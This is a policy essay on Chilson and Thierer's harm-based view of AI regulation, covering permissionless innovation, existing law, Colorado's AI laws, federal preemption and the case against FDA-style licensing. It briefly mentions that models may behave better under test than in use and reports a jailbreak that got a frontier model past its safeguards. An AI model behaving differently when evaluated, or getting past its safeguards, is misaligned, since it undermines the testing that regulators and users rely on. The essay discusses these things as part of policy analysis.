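# Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer on regulating AI by its harms

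## Who they are and where the idea comes from

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer are American technology-policy analysts who think the law should punish harmful uses of artificial intelligence but leave the development of AI models largely unregulated. In their view, someone who commits fraud with a chatbot should face the same fraud law as anybody else, and the company that built the chatbot should not have needed permission to release it. They expect existing laws to cover most harmful uses and Congress to fill any gaps it finds. Since 2025 they have also come to accept a federal role in the safety of the most capable systems, Thierer before Chilson.

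Thierer has worked on digital policy since 1991, mostly at free-market think tanks. According to the R Street Institute's page *Adam Thierer*, he worked at the Adam Smith Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation. He then spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, and moved to R Street in 2022.

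Chilson started as a software developer and became a telecommunications lawyer. He joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, in January 2014, according to *Neil Chilson*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. There he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, later the acting chairman, and became chief technologist (acting chief technologist, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*). In that job he convened a workshop on "informational injury", the harm people suffer when others misuse their data. A policy of punishing harms has to define what counts as an injury. His book, *Getting Out of Control: Emergent Leadership in a Complex World*, is about emergent order, which forms from many people's separate decisions without anyone directing it, as market prices do. Thierer draws on the same tradition, and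 opens his best-known book with a line from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who did most to develop the idea.

Their employers have similar aims. Former employees of the Heartland Institute founded R Street, Thierer's employer, in 2012. Its mission, according to *About R Street*, is to support "free markets and limited, effective government". The Abundance Institute (2025), where Chilson is head of AI policy, told the White House it wants a culture and policy environment where emerging technologies can "grow, thrive, and reach their full potential". The two men's professional circles also overlap. The Abundance Institute's chief executive once directed the technology policy program at Mercatus, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*.

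Some of the money comes from technology companies. Google (2025) names the Abundance Institute among the groups that get its "most substantial contributions", and the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* (2021) counts Mercatus among 58 organizations that had taken money from each of Google, Facebook and Amazon since 2015. This funding is weak evidence of a group's views, since Google's list also includes Access Now, a digital-rights group that often wants tighter rules for companies like Google. R Street takes no government money. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* (2024) records a grant of $1.25 million over two years for its general operations.

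### Permissionless innovation

The underlying idea takes its name from Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the expanded edition of a book he first published in 2014. He begins by asking whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new, which he calls the permission question. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, they must, and they get approval only once they can prove the invention will cause no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they may go ahead by default, society deals with problems as they arise, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to stop them.

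That is a severe definition of the rival view, the precautionary principle, since hardly anyone asks for proof of no harm at all. Thierer partly concedes this in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, writing that the principle is "not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest". The OECD notes that the principle's defenders even consider it vital for innovation, because it gives developers procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, complain that some policymakers now treat any precaution about technology as a kind of Luddism.

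Thierer's main argument is about opportunity cost, the value of whatever a choice makes you give up. People can at least imagine the benefit of blocking a harmful product, but nobody sees the loss when a regulator blocks a useful one, because the product never exists. Officials who plan around worst cases therefore tend to underestimate what they are giving up, and "best-case scenarios will never come about". He also argues that people learn which risks are real mostly through trial and error, so a rule that forbids the trial also prevents them from gathering evidence that might have shown the rule was unnecessary.

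Thierer does allow exceptions, and much of the later quarrel over AI is about them. He added a section to the 2016 edition on when precaution makes sense because, he explains, readers of the first edition kept asking. He writes that an invention could call for "at least a light version of the precautionary principle" if the harm it threatens is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples are uranium and bazookas. According to a table in the section, precaution might be justified when the harm is very likely, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. It generally isn't when the harm is very unlikely, psychological, far off or on an "unclear timeline", reversible, and trivial.

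The table has five conditions, but the sentence has only four, leaving out high probability. Thierer also doesn't explain what to do with a harm that falls partly in each column. Suppose somebody fears that a future AI model could help a small group make a pandemic pathogen. The harm is physical, irreversible and catastrophic, but its probability is disputed and its timeline is unclear. The test rules out precaution if every condition must hold, but it might well call for some if the conditions are considerations to weigh. Thierer would settle such cases by benefit-cost analysis, which is hard to do when nobody can put a defensible number on the probability.

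Three years later, in *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), another post on the same blog, he sorted the exceptions by how strict the remedy is. He applied the full list of five conditions to outright bans. Permit systems, such as those the Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines, are "somewhat easier to justify" because they delay innovation without ending it. Large aircraft and drugs "obviously deserve greater scrutiny". He wrote that it would be imprudent to ban the development of all new AI for fear of a "Terminator scenario". Few people propose a ban that broad, and rejecting it leaves open whether a handful of very powerful models should require permits, as large aircraft do.

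### The same idea in legal terms

Lawyers call the two defaults ex ante and ex post. An ex ante rule imposes duties before any harm occurs, as when a drug company must satisfy the FDA before it sells a pill. An ex post rule imposes penalties or damages afterwards, as when a careless driver pays for an injury. Thierer suggests an ex post rule for private drones, with operators liable in court for the damage they do.

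Harm-based regulation applies when there is a concrete injury or harmful use. A law against cloning someone's voice to rob their relatives is harm-based, but a duty that applies to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is not, because it applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. A technology-neutral rule treats an act the same way whatever the tool, so a forged signature is forgery whether the forger used a pen or an image generator. Dickinson uses the line "Fraud is still fraud" to defend such general rules in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law article that cites Thierer.

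The developer of a model builds it, and the deployer puts it to use. If a bank licenses a model from an AI company to screen loan applicants, the AI company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is.

Relying on existing laws is a different position from punishing harm only after it happens, because existing law includes a fair amount of prior approval. For example, a maker of medical devices may need FDA clearance before selling a scanner, with or without AI inside.

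### The 1990s precedent

Thierer cites the internet as evidence that his default works. Until the early 1990s, the US government barred commercial use of the network. Thierer quotes a 1982 handbook in which MIT warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's government-run ancestor, was "both anti-social and illegal". The government then opened the network to business, and Congress and the Clinton administration chose to regulate it lightly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 did not extend the rules for broadcasters and telephone companies to the internet. Its Section 230 shielded online intermediaries from most liability for what their users post. In 1997 the administration declared in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* that "the private sector should lead", and a 1998 law blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet.

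Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2024 that this policy had allowed digital technologies to be "born free", meaning they started without a licensing regime or a dedicated regulator. He wants the same for AI, and he asked Congress to regulate the outputs of AI systems rather than the inputs used to build them.

Section 230 is an awkward precedent for a view built on punishing harm after it happens. It imposes no duties in advance, but it also removes much of the liability afterwards. It protects platforms from most suits over a libel that a user posts, though the user can still be sued. This fits the idea of holding the misuser liable rather than the toolmaker, and in the same testimony Thierer called it optimal to extend the protection to new AI systems. But if the misuser is anonymous, abroad or broke, the victim may have no one to sue.

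In his *Submitted Statement* (2024) to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Thierer illustrates the payoff with a Bureau of Economic Analysis figure of $4 trillion for the US digital economy's gross output in 2022. Gross output counts sales between firms as well as final sales, so it overstates the sector's share of GDP. He told the House subcommittee that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and that it is difficult to name any from Europe. The gap between the US and Europe is real, but European examples include Germany's SAP and ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips.

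It is much harder to say how much of the gap comes from policy. Thierer's best evidence is the opening of the network, because the rule changed while the country stayed the same. But the World Wide Web, which came from a European physics laboratory, arrived in the same few years, and the boom owes something to both. The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence. In the book he reports a ranking of the ten most innovative companies in which nine are American, but those nine include IBM, 3M and Procter & Gamble, which were already very large long before Section 230 existed.

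Thierer supplies several rival explanations. He writes that Europeans attach more stigma to business failure and prize stability. In an interview published by the Manhattan Institute, he traces Europe's precautionary rules partly to these attitudes and says the rules then dried up venture capital. But if dislike of risk produces both strict rules and fewer start-ups, comparing the two will make the rules look more damaging than they are. His House testimony also credits skilled immigrants, foreign investors and American universities. The United States also had a market of a quarter of a billion people who mostly shared a language. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar whom Dickinson cites on the other side of the question, calls the supposed trade-off between digital regulation and innovation a "false choice". Light regulation probably helped, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show by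 how much.

Frontier AI resembles the early web in some respects. Both are general-purpose technologies that change faster than Congress can legislate, and in the 1990s nobody could have written a sensible list of permitted websites. They differ mostly in how much harm a mistake can do and whether it can be undone. A bad web start-up in 1998 lost its investors' money, or leaked some customers' data, and then closed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. The companies training frontier models are also few and very rich, so the picture of the small inventor waiting for government permission fits them badly, though it fits many of the firms that build on their models.

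### The 2022 paper on algorithms

Chilson and Thierer wrote a blog post together on speech regulation in 2020. The Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project published their first joint work on algorithms, *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, on November 2, 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out. In it, they warn that many separate bills could together amount to one of the largest expansions of economic regulation in recent history. They object equally to the Democrats' Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make larger companies file impact assessments with the FTC, and to Republican bills that would make platforms prove their content moderation is politically unbiased. They also criticize academic proposals for an "FDA for Algorithms" and a Federal Robotics Commission. They write that such systems would treat new algorithms as "guilty until proven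 innocent".

Instead of new mandates, Chilson and Thierer propose existing remedies: tort and contract suits, class actions, product recalls, consumer protection law and anti-discrimination law. They accept audits but think companies and professional bodies should arrange them for themselves. To show what mandates could cost, they cite the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. The European Commission's own study estimated that the required quality management system alone would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain, which would hurt a small firm far more than a large one.

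Thierer was blunter when writing alone. He announced the paper in a 2022 blog post, *Tech Regulation Will Increasingly Be Driven Through the Prism of Algorithmic Fairness*, in which he wrote of "Code Cops" and argued that if code is speech, algorithms are too, which would give developers a First Amendment defense.

The joint paper discusses harms involving bias, privacy, child safety and content moderation, but not catastrophic risk, which affects how well its arguments apply to frontier models. Chilson and Thierer make two practical objections to certifying algorithms in advance. The first is that nobody can judge the fairness of a learning algorithm without the data it learns from, so a certificate for the algorithm alone would be meaningless. That is true of an untrained algorithm, but a finished frontier model has already learned from its data, and testers can examine it. The second is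 that developers release new versions weekly or even daily and would have to slow down to "the speed of government". This objection applies much better to frontier models. In 2023 the two wrote a second joint paper, on licensing.

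## What they propose and how it would work

Together, Chilson and Thierer's proposals form a procedure. Lawmakers first name a harm, then check whether an existing law covers it. If none does, they pass a narrow rule against that harm. When somebody breaks a rule, the wrongdoer or the business that deployed the AI is held responsible before the company that built the model.

A lending example shows how this works and where it gets difficult. Suppose a bank, the deployer, buys a credit-scoring model from a software company, the developer. The model never sees an applicant's race, and nobody at either company intended it to discriminate, but it rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants who are just as likely to repay.

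### Existing law first

Thierer told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that many existing laws cover harms from AI. He listed unfair and deceptive practices law, civil rights laws, product recall authority, product defects law and common law remedies, which judges have developed case by case for wrongs like negligence. Deceptive practices law, for example, covers a company that lies about what its chatbot can do, and recall authority covers a car with dangerous driving software. As evidence, he cited a 2023 statement in which officials from four federal agencies, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), said they could enforce their existing laws on automated systems. He also cited the Massachusetts attorney general's 2024 advice that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else.

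Thierer accepts a new rule where the law has a gap. His example in May 2025 was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House had just passed by 409 votes to 2. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It puts no duties on the companies that build image generators. It is also close to technology-neutral, since it covers real photographs as well as fakes.

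The law to check for the bank is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination in lending. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of their race or something that stands in for it. The bank's problem is the other kind, disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that hurts one group more and that the lender can't justify.

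Until July 2026, the bank would have been in legal trouble. For decades Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the Act, included an "effects test", so a lender could break the law without meaning to. The CFPB, which now writes the regulation, removed the test in a rule that it issued on April 22, 2026, and that took effect on July 21. Its page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, now states that the Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. The written arguments run until January 12, 2027.

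So if the bank makes car loans, an applicant who relies on the federal credit law now has to show intent or a proxy for race. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, but federal agencies are enforcing it less. The housing department told staff in September 2025 to put claims of intentional discrimination first, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026 it proposed rescinding its own disparate-impact regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that this would leave the protection in place but make it harder to enforce. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, deferred its upcoming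 fair lending exams, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

Chilson and Thierer could correctly answer that the CFPB's change is technology-neutral, since it applies equally to a human loan officer. Someone who thinks only intentional discrimination is a harm may be content with the result. But the change weakens the claim that existing law addresses the problem, because one of the four agencies whose authority Thierer cited in 2025 had given up the relevant part of that authority a year later.

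Harms can also be hard to detect. A rejected loan applicant can't tell from her own letter how the model treats everybody else. Examiners can see the pattern across thousands of loan files, but only if somebody sends them to look.

### Colorado's rule in advance

Colorado tried to make companies look for such patterns themselves. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI, would have required both the bank and the software company to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it also called for risk management programs, annual impact assessments and notice to the attorney general of any discrimination. A competent assessment might well have found the bank's problem before any applicant complained. But lenders whose models had no such problem would also have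 had to pay for assessments, which is the usual drawback of an ex ante rule. Thierer made the Act one of his main examples of overreach and often quoted Governor Jared Polis, who signed it while warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime".

Colorado's AI Act never took effect, so nobody will find out how well it would have worked. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* recounts that Elon Musk sued and the Justice Department joined in. A federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The legislature replaced the act in May.

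The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The bank will have to tell applicants that it uses the model. Within thirty days of a rejection, it must explain in plain language what part the model played. It must also give applicants who ask a way to correct their data and, where "commercially reasonable", a review by a human. A federal credit notice is enough if it contains the same information. The software company has to tell the bank what the model is for, what kinds of data went into it and where it is known to fail. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix the violation.

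If a court finds that the bank's decisions broke the state's anti-discrimination law, it will divide the fault between the bank and the software company. The software company pays only if the bank used the model in a way its maker intended, marketed or contracted for. Since the company sold the model for lending, it could owe a share. That seems a sensible refinement of the deployer-first rule, because a company can less plausibly argue that it only made the tool when the harm comes from a use it advertised.

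The new law is much closer to what Chilson and Thierer want than the old one was, though its notice and documentation duties still apply before anyone is hurt. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements. The objection is a good one in the lending case, because an applicant who receives a notice learns that a model scored her but still has no way of knowing that it scores Black applicants lower.

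### Chilson's requests to the White House

The fullest list of concrete proposals comes from Chilson and his colleague Josh Smith, without Thierer. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, they submitted *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson and Smith 2025), which asked for an executive order establishing "use-based" regulation. The order would recognize that AI models are general-purpose software and "pose no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes". Regulators would oversee a bank's use of AI in lending, for example, but not the underlying model.

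They also suggested three laws for Congress:

- A "negative liability" law would limit what developers of general-purpose models owe for damage that third parties do with them.
- A safe harbor law would set out some light-touch practices, and a developer that followed them would be exempt from other state and federal regulatory requirements.
- A right to compute law would let government restrict the lawful use of computing power only where the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law, and a cap on the size of training runs would have to pass it. The idea came from a Montana bill, since enacted, whose title also mentions shutdowns of AI-controlled critical infrastructure.

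Chilson and Smith argue for limiting developers' liability because developers generally don't control how others adapt or use a general-purpose model. They expect that developers held responsible for those uses would restrict their models too much and steer them away from controversial topics, and that lawsuits would hurt small and open-source developers most. They favor the approach of New York's deepfake law, which targets the people who make and spread harmful fakes. They wanted the Justice Department to intervene in suitable lawsuits to argue that liability should fall on the most proximate cause of harm.

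If the bank had built its own scoring tool on a general-purpose chatbot model, the bank would be responsible for the results, and the chatbot's developer would probably be protected. The software company in the original example would not be protected, at least under Chilson and Smith's wording, because it built a model for lending.

The remaining proposals concern how agencies make rules. A White House office would judge every proposed federal AI regulation using a cost-benefit rubric that covers productivity, compliance costs, competition with China and ease of enforcement. The office would also consider whether the rule would "significantly reduce empirical and significant risks" and which useful applications it might delay. This approach would suit a rule about lending, where regulators can count rejected loans and add up the cost of audits, better than a rule about a harm that has never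 happened, for which they have no record to count.

A federal regulatory sandbox would let companies in regulated industries agree with agencies on temporary relief from particular rules. A bank might try a new kind of rejection letter, for instance, while the agency watched the results. The sandbox's staff would monitor participants and recommend permanent changes to the law, including new protections where they found gaps. They would also serve as a "pro-innovation advocate" to the agencies, a role that could conflict with monitoring the participants.

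Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, presented much of the same list to a House subcommittee in April, this time as a way to protect competition. He cited the economist George Stigler, who argued that established firms often use regulation to keep rivals out. Fixed compliance costs do burden small firms more, but a liability shield would probably benefit the largest developers most, because they have the most users and the most money to lose.

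### Washington and the states

Both men want Congress to preempt rules like Colorado's, which means overriding them with federal law. Thierer told the House in May 2025 that more than 1,000 AI-related bills had appeared in less than five months, and that a start-up could face hundreds of different definitions and requirements. He proposed a learning-period moratorium, a temporary federal bar on state AI regulation. He cited as precedents the 1998 law against discriminatory internet taxes and a 2004 law that held off rules for commercial human spaceflight. Neither is a close match, because the tax ban was narrow and the spaceflight law restrained a federal regulator rather than the states. Congress also made the tax ban permanent in 2016, so a learning period may not end.

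The House committee he was addressing had just put a ten-year moratorium into that year's budget bill. To satisfy the rules for budget bills, lawmakers revised the measure to withhold federal money from states that regulated AI models. Chilson and Smith had proposed a similar mechanism in March. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Two months later Thierer (2025) brought a House Judiciary subcommittee a more detailed plan, which would:

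- bar states from regulating frontier models and the labs that build them, and leave oversight of their safety to federal bodies, chiefly CAISI;
- bar states from requiring bias audits or impact assessments in advance, while leaving them free to punish harmful uses afterwards under general laws;
- set up a standing federal working group to coordinate what remained, such as common definitions for child safety rules.

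States would keep control of AI in their own policing, schools and elections. Thierer also told Congress it could consider new "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

Thierer summed up the division as development versus use, with Washington responsible for the first and the states for the second. The lending example shows that this is not quite where he draws the line. Colorado's 2024 Act required the bank to assess its use of the model in advance, and Thierer would have preempted that requirement even though it governed use. His plan therefore depends on when a rule applies as well as whom it regulates, and a preemption statute that mentioned only "development" might leave bias audits by lenders untouched.

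At the same hearing, Hank Johnson, the senior Democrat, raised a more serious difficulty. He warned that preempting state AI laws would also wipe out common law claims unless Congress said otherwise, according to the House Judiciary Committee's record, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). He relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked patients' lawsuits. Thierer's written testimony quotes the same provision as a precedent for preemption. The FDA had vetted the device in that case before it went on sale, but AI customers would have no such protection under Thierer's plan. A carelessly worded statute could also take away their common law claims, which are among the remedies he lists. Congress could avoid this with a clause that preserves general tort law.

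The White House's National Policy Framework, from March 2026, is a four-page set of recommendations to Congress. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defended it as the president's "term sheet" for negotiations. He says it would preempt state AI laws but let states continue to enforce generally applicable laws and keep control of zoning and their own use of AI. It also covers child safety, AI-enabled fraud and intellectual property.

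Drafts in Congress have since tied preemption to new federal duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Colorado's new lending rules would probably mostly survive, since they mainly concern how AI is used. A draft from Senate negotiators in September went further. It would override state AI laws, but it would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither draft had become law by early December. If the Senate's terms prevailed, Chilson and Thierer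 would get the preemption they want, along with the kind of federal veto they oppose.

### Is it neutral, and is it immunity?

It is odd for people who favor technology-neutral rules to ask for a moratorium or a liability shield that applies only to AI. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doesn't make this objection outright but gives grounds for it. It argues that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such, partly because nobody can define it, and challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from the definition in Colorado's 2024 Act. A federal law that stops states from regulating AI would also need a definition. Colorado's new law refers to "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI, but its drafters still had to exempt calculators and spell-checkers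 by name.

Thierer has a reasonable answer on the moratorium. He told the House that states could still pass technology-neutral rules, so the moratorium would remove only laws that single out AI, much as the 1998 law removed only taxes that singled out the internet. But he added that these neutral rules must not "interfere with interstate algorithmic commerce". Under that condition, a state could lose a neutral law just because it was expensive for AI companies.

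The answer doesn't support the liability shield, which would change the ordinary rules of responsibility for one kind of product. Its defenders might say that courts rarely blame the maker of spreadsheet software for a bad loan, and that AI developers deserve the same treatment. If courts would treat them the same anyway, the shield adds little beyond certainty. If courts would hold AI developers more responsible, perhaps because those developers know more about how people misuse their products, the shield is a special favor.

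In 2026 Chilson defended the White House framework against critics who called it immunity for AI companies and compared it to Section 230. He wrote that "the point of preemption isn't immunity, it is consistency". Section 230, he said, limited indirect liability under existing legal theories, whereas the framework would stop states from inventing new duties and new grounds for suing developers over what third parties do. A year earlier, however, he had asked for a law limiting developers' liability for such third-party damage, and he and Smith had offered that law as an example of preemptive legislation.

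The two positions are compatible if the 2026 statement describes only the framework, which is how it more naturally reads. Chilson can then fairly say that the framework isn't immunity, although the law he asked for in 2025 would still be a partial immunity, much like Section 230. His 2026 essay neither repeats nor withdraws that request. The positions are also compatible if the 2025 request covered only new kinds of state claims, but its wording has no such limit. Chilson and Smith also complained that plaintiffs "currently" had strong incentives to sue developers, which suggests that they had existing claims in mind as well.

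## Why they oppose government approval of AI models

Under pre-approval, or licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government clears it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings. On June 5 the Federalist Society published Chilson and Thierer's response, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*.

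Chilson and Thierer argued against government approval again in May 2026, this time in response to a Republican White House. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, partly walked back the remark. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), their reply to Hassett, is the fullest version of their case.

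### What drug approval costs and what it buys

Their central argument is Thierer's old one about opportunity cost, now illustrated with deaths from slow drug approval. The public blames the FDA for approving a harmful drug but seldom for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting for a useful one, so officials lean toward delay. Chilson and Thierer argue that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm because it would hold up work across the whole economy.

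Their lead example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. By their account, the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They write that beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general cause tens of thousands per decade. But at that rate, beta blockers alone would account for tens of thousands of deaths in a decade, so they look like an unusually bad case and a poor guide to the harm an average delay causes. American doctors are also allowed to prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, so some patients could have taken propranolol for blood pressure before 1978.

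Chilson and Thierer credit the beta-blocker figure only to "experts". The broader figure resembles Dale Gieringer's estimate, published in the *Cato Journal* in 1985, of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade. Gieringer also estimated that the FDA's caution had prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade compared with looser regulation abroad. These estimates still support the critics, but they are rough and predate the 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees for faster reviews.

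One beta blocker is also an example in favor of government approval. Practolol went on sale in Britain in 1970 and was withdrawn from general use within a few years, after it badly damaged some patients' eyes. The FDA never approved it. The agency also withheld approval of thalidomide in the early 1960s, while the drug was causing birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

A count of lives saved and lost omits the information that approval produces. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined this with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as mandatory testing plus a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more, because the regulator probably wants stronger evidence than the company does. The findings go into the drug's label, where doctors can use them. A company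 with more drugs on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

They do doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, and its likely harms, such as liver damage, are well known and occur at measurable rates across thousands of patients. A frontier model's behavior can change when somebody trains it further or connects it to new software. Nobody has a full list of what might go wrong, let alone the odds. Testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, a practice called "red teaming", but they tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better under test than in use.

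The best academic work on the FDA analogy gives Chilson and Thierer considerable support, though for different reasons from theirs. They object that the FDA is too cautious, while Carpenter and Ezell argue that an FDA for AI couldn't yet know enough to do its job and might approve a dangerous model as easily as it blocks a safe one.

Carpenter and Ezell also allow that this could change. Under the 1906 drug law, the federal government could inspect and remove drugs only after they went on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as the science of testing improved. AI oversight might develop the same way, starting with reporting duties. But they acknowledge that a society may not recover from the most severe harms well enough to learn from them.

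### A tool with no single use

A regulator can test whether a blood pressure pill lowers blood pressure. Chilson and Thierer point out that there is no equivalent test for a general-purpose model, since the same model might help to read medical scans, translate records and find security holes. In 2023 they argued that the experts on AI safety in cars work at the highway safety agency and know little about AI in policing or music. An agency in charge of every use would need expertise in all of them, and it would become "a shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

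That is a strong argument against a single agency for all of AI, but a weaker one against testing frontier models for a few dangerous abilities, because testers can find out whether a model helps people break into computers without listing everything else it does. The government already does some of this testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has agreements with frontier developers to test models before release. Chilson and Thierer insist, however, that any safety evaluation must also count the benefits lost to delay, such as faster diagnoses and better-defended hospitals. A test for hacking ability can't measure those benefits, especially since hospital security staff want much the same ability as attackers do.

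Their argument about speed is less careful. They contrast the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to get from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models "often come and go". The first figure covers mostly research and trials, while the second is a product's life on the market. A more useful comparison is between the length of a review and the life of a model. A voluntary program that President Trump ordered in June 2026 provides for 30 days of testing before release, which is about 7 to 10 percent of a model's life. A leaked earlier draft had a 90-day window, which would be 20 to 30 percent. Delays of that size are a real drawback, though much shorter than the FDA's, and a mandatory review could run longer. Chilson made a better point about the draft when he noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favored the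 draft order, cite him and agree that CAISI might not have the staff to keep up.

### Large firms, surveillance and speech

Chilson and Thierer expect licensing to protect the large firms it is supposed to restrain, since start-ups, university labs and open-source developers would have the most trouble handling the paperwork and the wait. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2023 they noted how warmly senators had received Altman's request for regulation and warned that established firms would help write the first rules. Some people who want more oversight share this worry. The Brookings essay that recounts Altman's request calls for effective oversight of large models but describes a license as "inherently an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment".

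How much this matters depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. A rule that covered only the most expensive models would spare most start-ups, which don't train such models. It would still be awkward for open models, because a small group that modifies one may have neither the staff nor the inside knowledge to test it properly. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best when regulators have only a few firms to watch. If so, a regulator would have some reason to prefer the concentrated market that Chilson and Thierer fear.

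In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer also warned that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules. The surveillance could be narrower than he suggests. Training a frontier model takes a huge data center, and Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could detect large training runs through the companies that supply the computing power. This method would stop working if cheaper training let small groups match the frontier. Carpenter and Ezell largely agree with Thierer about foreign developers, and they consider international coordination far more important for AI than for drugs.

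Chilson and Thierer's last argument is constitutional. They write that AI tools earn "some First Amendment protection" because they are information technologies, and that drug-style approval "sounds an awful lot like" a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow such orders. The argument has some support in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But programmers read source code to learn how a program works, and nobody reads a model's weights that way, so the argument is stronger for what a model writes than for the model itself. It is also stronger against an agency that judges whether answers are biased or misleading than against one that checks whether a model can hack a power company.

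### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government blocked two frontier models from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, although there was no licensing law. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable system for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a version for the public with strict safeguards.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, reconstructs the start of the affair in *Leviathan Waking*. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The section that set up the voluntary testing program stated that it did not authorize a mandatory license. A few days after Anthropic released Fable 5, officials learned of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. They demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, but Anthropic didn't. Ball stresses that outsiders knew little about any of this, including how serious the jailbreak was and how clearly the officials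 had explained their concern.

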